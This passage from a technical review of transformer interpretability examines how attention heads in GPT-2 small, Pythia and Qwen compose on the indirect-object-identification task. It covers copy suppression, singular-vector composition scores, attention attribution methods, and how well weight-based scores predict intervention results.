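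To measure how much of the head's behavior this account explains, they kept only the part of its output from each source token that lowers that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly as the next token. They replaced the rest with mean values. The KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 76.9% smaller than when they ablated the head's whole direct effect.

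That figure has three caveats. First, many other heads in layers 9 to 11 also score above 50% on the same kind of test, so the baseline is not zero. Second, the account covers only 45% of the head's effect when measured by the average absolute change in loss on each token, because on many tokens the head matters little and does something else. Third, the test uses the attention weights from the normal run. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed those weights from the unembedding directions alone, they recovered 25%. Counting related words such as "prison" and "prisons" together and fitting a scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. The account is therefore good at describing what the head writes and weaker at predicting when it attends.

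The IOI task is a special case. The name movers write "Mary", and the negative heads read that into their queries and attend to "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' output with output from prompts with unrelated names, head 10.7 attended to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to the first "John", and for 11.10 the difference fell to 0.0006. So Q-composition happens twice in a row at the end of this circuit, from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers and from the name movers to the negative heads. (Name mover 10.0 can't take part for head 10.7, since the two are in the same layer.)

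Even here, the queries depend on more than the prediction. The researchers split the output of 9.6 and 9.9 into a part along the unembedding direction of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more to the head's preference for "Mary", and nobody has explained what it represents.

### How copy suppression produces backup behaviour

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Copy suppression partly explains why the drop was so small. Without the name movers, no component predicts "Mary" as strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and lower the right answer's logit by less. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured the change in every later head's direct effect, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total compensation.

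The backup name movers attend less to "Mary" while the regular name movers are writing "Mary", and more once that output disappears.

| | When a name mover writes a name | When the head attends to that name | After an ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| negative heads | attend to it more | lower its logit | less suppression |
| backup heads | attend to it less | raise its logit | more copying |

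This is also Q-composition, and it is visible in the weights. For 141 names, McDougall and colleagues multiplied the name movers' OV matrices by the later heads' QK matrices to see whether copying a name raised or lowered that name's attention score. It raised the score in the negative heads and lowered it in the backup heads.

However, removing the direction of "Mary" from the name movers' output barely changed what most backup heads did, so the signal that controls them is in the remaining directions, not in the prediction itself. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 learned backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. That may be true of the backups, but McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't depend on it.

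Copy suppression can also exist without any composition. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head slightly adjusts what the copying head does, but the two run in parallel, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) raises a question about the earlier claim that head 10.7 in GPT-2 supports true facts by suppressing false statements in the prompt. If the head suppresses copying in general, it should suppress a true statement in the prompt just as readily.

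### How small a model can solve the task?

GPT-2 small learned all of this while training to predict web text. To find out what the task itself requires, Adhikari trained tiny models on that task alone. The sequences are the symbolic ones described earlier, with two names, a repeat of one of them, and a final marker where the answer belongs. The models have no MLP layers or normalization.

- With no attention layer, the model gives each of the six names a probability of about 1/6.
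- With one layer and one head of width 8, it narrows the choice to the two names in the sequence and gives each about 0.5.
- With one layer and two heads of width 4, it is always right.

The single head fails because the final marker attends about equally to the tokens and copies whatever it finds. In the two-head model, the first head attends to the two names in the first clause and writes roughly their sum. The second writes roughly the right name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs cancels the wrong name:

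(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

In this format the third name is always the one to exclude, so adding the outputs of a head that copies the first two names and a head that subtracts the third would give the answer. This requires neither composition nor a head that detects repetition. Adhikari's second head attends to the third name and to the name that isn't repeated. Because the model has only one layer, the head's keys can't encode which name is repeated. The third name can affect the head's attention to the first two names only by changing how much weight is left for both.

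Position does much of the work. Without position embeddings, the same two-head model reached only about 70% accuracy.

Adhikari's two-layer model, which lost all its accuracy without Q-composition, looks more like GPT-2. Its first head attends from the final marker to the two names in the first clause, so the second head's queries at the marker can contain both names. The model could have used the one-layer solution by writing along separate directions in the two layers, but it learned to compose instead. This only weakly supports Adhikari's suggestion that training easily produces composition, because each head in the two-layer model is twice as wide.

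Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be more complicated than their tasks require, because the models have to do many things at once. I would conclude only that the tiny model can do the task with two heads because the names always appear in the same three positions. In ordinary sentences, the number of words between the names varies, and either name may come first in a clause. A model then has to work out from the text which name is repeated, and the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers is one way to use the result.

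### Looking for the circuit elsewhere

Most of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 medium, as in GPT-2 small, a few heads have most of the direct effect on the logits, but not all of these heads attend to the two names.

The second mention of the name also seems to be important in the Pythia models. Chen and colleagues measured how much each mention of the repeated name contributes to predicting that name again. In all five models they tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the second mention contributed less than the first, and in three of them its contribution was negative. A circuit that reads the second mention and suppresses the name would produce this result, but the result doesn't identify the heads involved.

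In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) replaced the residual stream at the second mention, in layers 3 to 5 of the fully trained Pythia-160M, with its value from a prompt that had a different name there. The logit difference fell from 3.79 to −0.33. Random vectors of the same length had almost exactly the same effect. The model therefore relies on what it has stored at the second mention, as GPT-2 does.

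Models may differ in how they suppress the repeated name. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads act mainly by changing the name movers' attention. In Pythia-160M, Dahiya and Blondin looked for the head that most lowers the repeated name's logit in the trained model, and found one that attends to that name and lowers its logit directly. Their search would favour direct suppressors, however, so Pythia-160M could also have a route through the name movers' queries.

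Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model family by ablating heads one after another until the logit difference fell by 80%.

| Model | Logit difference before | Largest drop from one ablation | Layer of that head | Ablations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 0.11 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 0.23 | 12 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 16 | 3 |
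| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1.86 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that the IOI circuit in Qwen2.5 is concentrated in one head, and attributes this to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. But this sharing also makes the counts hard to compare, because removing one set of values in these models disables all six or seven heads that use it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, that is half the heads in the layer.

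The critical heads in the two larger Qwen models can't be S-inhibition heads or name movers of the GPT-2 type either, because they are in layer 0 and have no earlier heads to read from. They may do something that every later step requires, such as preparing the representation of each token. Venkatesh's finding that the same layer was critical for recalling facts supports this interpretation, but Venkatesh didn't try to identify what the heads do.

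Dahiya and Blondin measured a logit difference of 3.79 in the trained Pythia-160M, about 13 times the 0.29 that Venkatesh measured for a model of the same name. The prompts differed, and on Venkatesh's set the smallest model barely preferred the right name. Because that preference was so small, the number of heads needed to remove 80% of it is weak evidence about the circuit the model uses when it performs the task well.

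## Which directions carry the signal between two heads?

A composition score gives one number for a pair of heads, averaged over all the directions the earlier head can write along. In GPT-2 small there are 64 of these, and the later head may use only one or two. For example, an S-inhibition head could steer a name mover along a single direction, with a signal that means either "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second". A link this narrow can have little effect on the average.

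### Scoring one component at a time

The singular value decomposition splits the writer's OV matrix into pieces, each with its own gain s_l and output direction u_l. To score one piece, or component, against the reader's matrix R, we put it into the usual formula in place of the whole writer. The gain appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, which leaves

C_l = ‖R u_l‖ / ‖R‖

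The squared score of the whole head is a weighted average of the components' squared scores:

C² = Σ_l q_l C_l²

where q_l is again component l's share of the writer's total squared strength. If all the gains are equal, each component counts for 1/64.

Suppose 63 of such a writer's components score exactly at chance, and the squared score of the last one is about 15 times higher.

| | Squared score | Score |
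|---|---|---|
| each of the 63 components | 0.0013 | 0.036 |
| the matching component | 0.0200 | 0.141 |
| the whole head | 0.0016 | 0.040 |

The whole head scores less than the pair 4.7 and 8.10, whose score of about 0.043 is typical of the pairs above chance. A search through whole-matrix scores would probably miss it.

Because the gain cancels, a component that the head hardly uses can have the highest score. The highest of 64 scores will also be above average by chance. If the scores came from a normal distribution, the highest would typically lie a little over two standard deviations above the mean, so a real outlier has to be well beyond that.

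Singular directions also may not be the right ones to look at. The decomposition makes them perpendicular, but a model doesn't have to store its signals along perpendicular directions. And if two gains are nearly equal, we could rotate the two directions within their plane and get almost the same matrix. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives empirical and analytical evidence that a head's singular vectors tend to align with the features the head uses, as long as the model represents those features as directions. Each case still needs an intervention to confirm the alignment.

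### Known pairs in GPT-2 small

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick examined pairs of heads that earlier patching work had linked. Scores computed from whole matrices were not reliably higher for these pairs than for random heads. They then split the writing heads into components.

| Composition | Writer | Reader | Components that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | name mover 9.9 | one or two in each writer |
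| V | duplicate-token head 3.0 | S-inhibition head 7.9 | components 1 and 2 |
| K | previous-token head 4.11 | induction head 5.5 | none |

Component numbers start at zero and follow decreasing order of gain, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest component of head 8.6. Its score with head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

The K-composition pair is an exception, because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, and that presumably takes many directions. The whole-matrix score works well here, since head 4.11 has the highest K-composition score of any writer with every induction head in Wang's map. Splitting heads into components helps find links that use few directions, but it can miss links that use many.

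To test whether the outlying components affect the model's behavior, the researchers set a component's gain to zero, rebuilt the head's weights, and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. They measured an inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the highest-scoring component of a single head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, although removing it from head 7.3 had little effect.

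They also tried keeping just one component in each of the four S-inhibition heads. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 with the highest-scoring components, and to 0.04 with the components that had the largest gains. The direction in which a head writes most strongly was therefore not the one that steered the name mover.

### Moving along one line

A single component writes along the same line whatever the input, so the researchers replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of component 8.10.1's output direction. They ran 200 IOI prompts, half with the repeated name first and half with it second.

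Pushing the output towards one end of the line made head 9.9 avoid whichever name came first, and pushing it towards the other end made the head avoid the second. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so the line must encode a place in the order rather than a particular name. Random heads and unrelated components didn't have this effect. The result agrees with the position signal that Wang and colleagues found by patching whole heads.

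Duplicate-token head 3.0 needs two directions to carry its signal. Adding a vector in the plane they span to the residual stream at one of the names, or subtracting it, also changed which name head 9.9 avoided. In long random sequences with some repeated tokens, the same two directions separated the repeated tokens from the others quite well.

Intervening on a few directions can give misleading results. A chosen direction may combine one part that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but normally stays constant. Patching along that direction changes the second part, which changes the model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues call this a subspace illusion.

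To address the problem, *Talking Heads* reports the effect of patching only the inhibition directions between minimally different prompts. The table compares this with two earlier results from Makelov and colleagues.

| Patch | Share of the logit difference removed | Prompts on which the answer flipped |
|---|---|---|
| inhibition components | 97.5% | 35% |
| baseline of Makelov and colleagues | −8% | 0% |
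| one direction optimised for this task | 111.5% | 45.1% |

The components have nearly as large an effect as a direction chosen specifically to change the answer. This is strong evidence that they affect the choice of name, but comparing effect sizes doesn't by itself rule out the illusion. The weight edits help more with that, because removing a component can't activate a route that the model wasn't using.

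### Picking an item from a list

On ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are most active in lists and in other places where the model should avoid repetition. The researchers therefore built a task called Laundry List. Each prompt names several things to buy, such as a pencil, a cup and a ball, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small does worse as the list grows and tends to give the last item whether or not it is correct.

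Changing a single component could move head 9.9's attention to the first or last item, but not to those in between. The researchers then varied three components together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. (One passage of the paper gives the third as a component of 8.6, which looks like a mistake.) They tried all 9,261 combinations of 21 values per component and recorded which item head 9.9 attended to most in each.

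The three-dimensional space divides into regions by list position. The first and last items each have their own region, and each additional item adds a wedge between them. When the list reaches about nine or ten items, the wedges become small and start to break up.

Setting the three components to a point in the right region raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-item lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy on four-item lists. Choosing the point required knowing the position of the right answer, so the edit is not a repair of the model. GPT-2 may fail partly because it writes the wrong position into this space, which the edit corrects. But the edited model still got about half of the eight-item lists wrong, so crowding in the space or some other limit also matters.

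Larger models also lose accuracy as lists grow, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten items, though nobody has shown that it uses the same mechanism. In Pythia-160M, the researchers found one S-inhibition head, 6.6, that signals to a name mover mostly through one component.

Component scores also led to a new pair, heads 8.3 and 9.9. Of all the components in earlier layers, 8.3.0 had the highest score with head 9.9's QK matrix, yet head 8.3 isn't part of the IOI circuit. Removing the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. After "I saw the book. I am reading the", it puts about 35% of its attention on "book", against about 5% when the verb doesn't suit the noun. Adding a large multiple of the component's direction to the stream raised head 9.9's attention to the word that head 8.3 had attended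 to, but only from 9% to 12% on average, and not on every example.

### Which signals caused this attention choice?

Component scores start from two heads, but Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from a single attention choice on one text. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the chosen source if those components hadn't written to that subspace. This builds on *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which showed that, for GPT-2 on the IOI task, an attention score is usually a sum of a few large terms when split along the singular directions of the QK matrix.

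The softmax gets in the way of adding up contributions, so they replace it with a linear measure called relative attention. For destination i and source j it is

c_ij = s_ij − (average of s_im over all the other sources m)

In the invented IOI scores given earlier, the S-inhibition heads lower the scores of both Johns and leave the score of "Mary" at 3. The relative attention to "Mary" still rises from 0.67 to 2, and we attribute this increase of 1.33 to the S-inhibition heads.

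Franco and Crovella state in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* that if the softmax weight on a source is above 1/n, an equal share among n sources, then its relative attention is positive. This is because the weight is above 1/n only when e^s for that source exceeds the average of the exponentials, and that average is never smaller than the exponential of the average score. So if we remove enough contributions to bring the relative attention down to zero, the weight can be at most 1/n.

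The search then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the text and record the stream vectors.
2. Split the relative attention into one term for each pair of singular directions of W_QK.
3. Keep the smallest set of terms that adds up to the total. Their directions make up the subspace.
4. Split the kept terms again by the earlier component that wrote each part of the stream, and keep the smallest set of components that adds up to the total.

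Suppose the relative attention is 6 and its terms are 5, 2, −1 and others that cancel out. The first two terms add up to 7, so their two directions are enough to account for it. If three components contribute 4, 2.5 and 0.5 along those directions, the first two components are enough, because removing what they wrote there leaves 6 − 6.5 = −0.5, and the head no longer prefers the source.

The singular directions come from the weights, but the size of each term depends on the stream vectors. The method therefore needs text as input, unlike the component scores in *Talking Heads*, and its results can vary from one text to another.

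Franco and Crovella found that the subspaces were consistently small. Removing the signals affected performance on the IOI task, though it barely changed the direction of the stream vectors. They traced whole circuits this way from one run per prompt, and the circuits performed about as well as those found by patching. They also found signals that direct a head's attention to an attention sink, a token (often the first) that heads attend to when they have little information to move. These signals were at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma-2 2B.

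The linear measure's weakness is that it averages the other sources' scores. Take four sources with scores of 3, 5, 0 and 0. The relative attention to the first is 3 − 5/3 = 1.33, so the method would look for what caused the head to attend there. But the softmax gives that source a weight of only 0.12, below an equal share of 0.25, because the second source takes most of the weight.

ACC++, the 2026 successor by Franco and colleagues, uses the actual softmax for this reason. It also treats each component-direction pair as a separate candidate. The earlier method chose directions and components separately, so a component that wrote along only one of the chosen directions was still linked to all of them. On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of links fell from 7,086 to 215. Across three tasks, most of the remaining signals used only one singular direction.

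Using these smaller circuits, Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 of GPT-2 small receives different signals depending on whether the right name comes first or second. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automatic labelling procedure describes as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This combines K- and Q-composition. When the right name comes first, head 9.9 depends on vaguer cues about parallel structure. The signals it receives at "to" in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity, which Franco and colleagues take as evidence of two mechanisms. A position signal that moves along one line, as in *Talking Heads*, would also produce a negative cosine, so the two cases may be more alike than their labels suggest.

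The labels are suggestive at best. For each signal, a language model proposes a description from the passages where the signal is strongest, and a judge model checks it on those passages mixed with random ones. The description fitted the strong passages significantly better than the random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses a similar method to label directions taken straight from the weights. It takes the top three singular vectors of each head's query, key, value and output matrices and counts the positive and negative directions of each vector as separate features, which makes 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads.

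### Two directions that all heads share

Heads might also share directions, in which case it would be a mistake to study one pair at a time. In August 2026, Wang pooled the scores of every head to find shared directions and tested whether deleting two of these directions would stop a model from copying.

1. Score a stream direction against the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, and against the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each squared score is the share of that matrix's squared strength that lies along the direction. Add them up, so that every matrix has one vote.
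2. Take the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals.
3. From these ten, keep the two with the highest ratio of positional score to token score. The first is the direction's squared score with a matrix of position vectors, and the second is its squared score with the token embeddings. Wang's reason is that copying depends on position, and deleting directions that carry content would damage everything.
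4. Remove the stream's component along both directions before every layer and before the unembedding.

Wang measured copying with the repeated-random-token test, using blocks of 128 tokens. The induction gain is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second. The table gives the share of this gain that each deletion removed.

| Model | Wang's pair | Activation PCA | Outlier dimensions | Positional PCA |
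|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 31.3% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 88.5% | 71.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 86.6% | −19.0% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 42.0% | 35.4% | 32.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 84.5% | 36.5% | 68.1% |

The same deletions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by these amounts in nats (the natural-log unit of loss).

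| Model | Wang's pair | Activation PCA | Outlier dimensions | Positional PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.6 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 8.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 9.7 | 7.2 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.4 | 9.3 |

Activation PCA deletes the two directions along which the middle layer's stream vectors vary most on ordinary text. The outlier method deletes the two coordinates with the largest typical values, and positional PCA deletes the two main directions of the matrix of position vectors. Deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3% of the gain in these models. In a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, random deletions destroyed 60–98% of the gain, so Wang excluded that model.

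Wang's pair is the only one of the four that removes more than 80% of copying in all six models. In the GPT-2 models, it also hurts performance on ordinary text far less than activation PCA does, so its effect there is fairly specific to copying.

I don't think we can say the same of the Pythia models. A model that gave each of 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, so adding 8 to 10 nats to a model's normal loss leaves it with almost no ability to predict any text, and copying would fail along with everything else. On Pythia-2.8B, positional PCA destroyed slightly more copying and did less damage. Wang did check that copying stops, and the loss on the second copy rises to within 0.8 to 2.2 nats of the loss on the first. But in the Pythia models, the loss on the first copy also rose, by 2.8 to 4.0 nats.

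The choice of the two directions depends heavily on the position ratio. On Pythia-160M, deleting the two directions with the highest totals destroyed only 46% of the gain. GPT-2's position vectors are among its weights, but Pythia has none because of its rotary encoding, so Wang ran the model on 32 sequences of random tokens and averaged the middle layer's stream vectors at each position. The ten candidates still come from the weights alone, but the choice among them needs activations. (The choice was at least stable. On Pythia-160M, anything from 4 to 128 sequences gave the same pair.)

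Deleting these two directions cuts every link through them in every layer at once, so it can't show which heads use them or whether they enter queries, keys or values. It is also unclear why the directions matter in Pythia, because the previous-token route to induction needs the residual stream to carry a token's identity, not its position.

### Queries and keys made of features

The methods so far describe a signal by the head that wrote it or by a direction taken from the weights. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes it by its meaning instead. The paper extends Anthropic's attribution graphs, which present the model's computation on one prompt as a network of causes.

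If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

s_ij = Σ_a Σ_b f_a(i) f_b(j) (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b) + terms for what the features miss

Here f_a(i) is the strength of feature a at position i, and d_a is its direction. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights and the features, while the strengths depend on the text. Suppose the destination has a feature for "an aunt's name comes next" with strength 2, the source has a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" with strength 3, and the bracket is 0.5. This pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

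A pair of features gives a reason for attending that we can read directly, whereas "head 8.6 through its third component" needs further experiments to interpret. Features also reflect how MLP layers have changed a signal, because they describe the total residual stream, while ACC++ stops at an MLP layer and can't trace what caused that layer's output.

But the expansion doesn't show which component wrote a feature. A feature at "Sally" may combine the output of several heads and MLP layers, so finding a composing pair of heads takes another step. The network that extracts the features also leaves part of the stream unexplained, and Franco and colleagues add that such networks have problems with stability and with the uniqueness of their features. Finding their own signals takes no extra training, but the signals were somewhat harder to describe. Automatic labels for them had a median accuracy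 of 0.60 to 0.70, depending on the model, compared with 0.76 for learned features in earlier work.

The two approaches could be combined. The network that extracts features reads from the residual stream and writes back to it through fixed matrices. Wang therefore suggests computing composition scores for features as writers and readers, as one does for heads, but leaves this to future work.

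## How well do weights predict the interactions that interventions find?

A composition score is computed from the weights alone, while path patching measures an effect on particular text. To compare them, we can rank head pairs by score and use the ranking as a prediction. If the weights predict well, the pairs that interventions find to be dependent when the model runs should be near the top.

Researchers have tested few pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by intervention, and most of those pairs come from the IOI circuit. If each of the four S-inhibition heads feeds each of the three name movers, the circuit has 12 query links among 9,504 pairs of heads. A score that ranked all 12 in its top 120 would save a researcher a lot of searching, but 90% of those 120 pairs would count as errors.

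Some of those apparent errors could be real links. Patching on the IOI task only reveals heads whose output changes when a name repeats, so it would miss a pair of heads that matters for closing brackets. The circuit is also incomplete for the IOI task itself, since heads outside it affect the logit difference. Recall, the share of known links that a score finds, is therefore easier to interpret than precision, the share of its top links that are known. A known link that the score misses is a failure, but an unknown link that it ranks highly may be real.

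### Counting heads instead of links

Yamagiwa and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They tested the Projection Kernel, their measure of how much two heads' subspaces overlap, against the composition score. For each kind of composition, they ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small by each measure. They then checked whether the heads in the top pairs belonged to one of seven classes from the IOI circuit, such as induction heads or name movers, which together include 36 of the model's 144 heads.

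They summarise each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. To compute it, we go down the list, note the precision at each positive, and average these values. Suppose a list of eight heads contains two positives. If they come first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the area is about 0.83. If they come fourth and eighth, the precisions are 1/4 and 2/8, and the area is 0.25, the share of positives in the list. A long list in random order scores about its share of positives, so the random baseline for GPT-2 small is 0.25.

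This test counts heads, so it doesn't check whether the two heads in a pair interact. A high score between a previous-token head and a backup name mover counts in a method's favour even if the two don't interact.

The answer key also differs from the intervention results in places. Twelve of its 36 heads weren't in the original IOI classes. Yamagiwa and colleagues added them because of how they attend on repeated random tokens. They also left out heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10, whose scores for the relevant behaviour were lower. These are the three heads that Wang and colleagues found to help the S-inhibition heads through their keys, so a method that ranked those links highly would lose precision.

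Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the test on BLOOM-560M, an open multilingual model, and Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, both of which have more heads. The table gives the area for each kind of link. The simple score is a version of the composition score that leaves out half of each head's weights, and linear CKA is a general measure of similarity between two matrices.

| Model | Share of positive heads | Measure | Query links | Key links | Value links |
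|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
| | | composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| | | simple score | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| | | linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.115 | Projection Kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 |
| | | composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 |
| | | simple score | 0.266 | 0.261 | 0.145 |
| | | linear CKA | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.193 |
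| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.122 | Projection Kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 |
| | | composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 |
| | | simple score | 0.152 | 0.379 | 0.135 |
| | | linear CKA | 0.096 | 0.093 | 0.088 |

In GPT-2 small, the composition score is clearly above 0.25 only for key links, and it does no better than a random order for query and value links. The Projection Kernel does much better for query and key links but barely beats a random order for value links. The raw areas are lower in BLOOM and Qwen2, but so is the share of positive heads. Averaged over the three kinds of link, the Projection Kernel's area is 1.6 times that share in GPT-2 small, 2.3 times in BLOOM and 2.1 times in Qwen2. The composition score's area is 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6 times the share, respectively.

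The simple score beats the full composition score in eight of the nine comparisons. On this test, the weights that the simple score leaves out mostly make the ranking worse, although they should be useful in principle.

### A preference for late layers

A method can also do well on this test by favouring the layers that contain many positives. In GPT-2 small, 13 of the 36 heads in layers 9 to 11 are positive, but only 2 of the 24 heads in layers 0 and 1 are. The composition score's top pairs include many early heads, often joined to heads near the end of the model, and this alone would lower its area. By contrast, linear CKA's 60 highest-scoring links, 20 of each kind, involve only 24 heads, most of them in late layers. It does best of all on value links in GPT-2 small but worse than a random order in Qwen2, so its good result probably reflects where the positives are more than any links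 between them.

The next table shows how many of the 20 highest-scoring pairs of each kind in GPT-2 small join two positive heads. For comparison, the first row covers all 9,504 pairs.

| Pairs | Both heads positive | At least one positive |
|---|---|---|
| all pairs | 6.1% | 43.9% |
| Projection Kernel, top 60 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| composition score, top 60 | 5.0% | 33.3% |
| composition score on preprocessed weights, top 60 | 0% | 15.0% |
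| linear CKA, top 60 | 36.7% | 85.0% |

The Projection Kernel's top links join two positive heads five times as often as random links, while the composition score's top links do so slightly less often than random ones. The composition score does even worse on preprocessed weights, although these are closer to what a head reads.

I think the composition score may still be useful. These figures are for raw scores across the whole model. Wang compares each pair only with pairs at the same distance, which should remove some of the preference for links between early and late layers. Ranking the writers for one reader is also easier than ranking every pair in the model, and previous-token head 4.11 did have the highest composition score for every induction head's keys.

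### Known links that the scores find and miss

Among the query links, the Projection Kernel's top 20 include those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and to two backup name movers, 10.1 and 10.6. Wang and colleagues found links of this kind by path patching, but these three are missing from the composition score's top 30. Among the key links, the Projection Kernel gives high scores to pairs of a previous-token head (such as 4.11 or 5.6) and an induction head. The composition score finds some of these pairs, but fewer.

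The contrast is similar in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined its two strongest previous-token heads and two strongest induction heads. The Projection Kernel was large for the links from both previous-token heads to the top induction head and small for all other pairs. The composition score was large for only one of these two links and was also relatively high for many other pairs.

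The clearest misses are the links into the S-inhibition heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues report a small Projection Kernel between the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads and the keys of the S-inhibition heads, so these links don't appear even in the top 30. However, path patching found that the main route into the S-inhibition heads runs through their values. Those value links are also missing from the top 20, where the only link between two heads from the IOI classes runs from name mover 10.0 to head 11.3.

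The link from head 3.0 to head 7.9 uses only two directions, which add at most 2 to a measure whose chance value is already 5.3. This would explain why the measure misses the link.

The top links also include many from head 4.7. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed that its output scores highly with the keys of many later heads, and its value input scores highly with the outputs of many earlier heads. They found that it is an identity head, in which each position attends mostly to itself. It may relay information from earlier heads to later ones, but later heads could also read the same information directly from the residual stream. This test counts its links as errors because the head isn't in any of the seven classes, but only an intervention could establish whether they are.

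### Freezing a group of heads chosen from the weights

Wang used an intervention to test a whole group of heads. To find groups, Wang built a network from the 717 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small whose scores stand out from those of other pairs at the same distance. Wang gave more weight to pairs that stood out for more than one kind of composition. The Louvain method, a standard algorithm, then split the network into groups with more links inside them than expected from the number of links each head has.

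This gave five groups of 19 to 38 heads. One group of 30 contained the five heads that behave most like induction heads on repeated random tokens. Five heads drawn at random would all land in the same group about 0.2% of the time. The five induction-like heads shared a group with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in each of ten runs with different random seeds.

Wang then froze these 30 heads, replacing the weighted average of each head's values with that average's mean over many texts. On blocks of random tokens followed by a copy, freezing raised the loss on the copy from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, almost as high as on the first occurrence. This removed 94.7% of the induction gain.

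The next table splits this result into parts. For each set of heads, Wang also froze five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads frozen | Number | Gain destroyed | Median of random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| the other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
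| 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| the whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the grouping because it leaves out the five induction heads. Its 25 heads, chosen from the weights alone, matter far more for copying than 25 random heads from the same layers.

Head 4.11 has the top key scores, but freezing it alone removed only 1.9% of the gain. Freezing the other 24 heads removed 13.5%, which is within the range for random sets. Freezing all 25 together removed 72.9%, much more than the sum of the two separate effects. Apparently, some of the 24 can compensate when head 4.11 is frozen, and 4.11 can compensate for them. Testing only the top-scoring writer would therefore have suggested that the induction heads barely depend on it.

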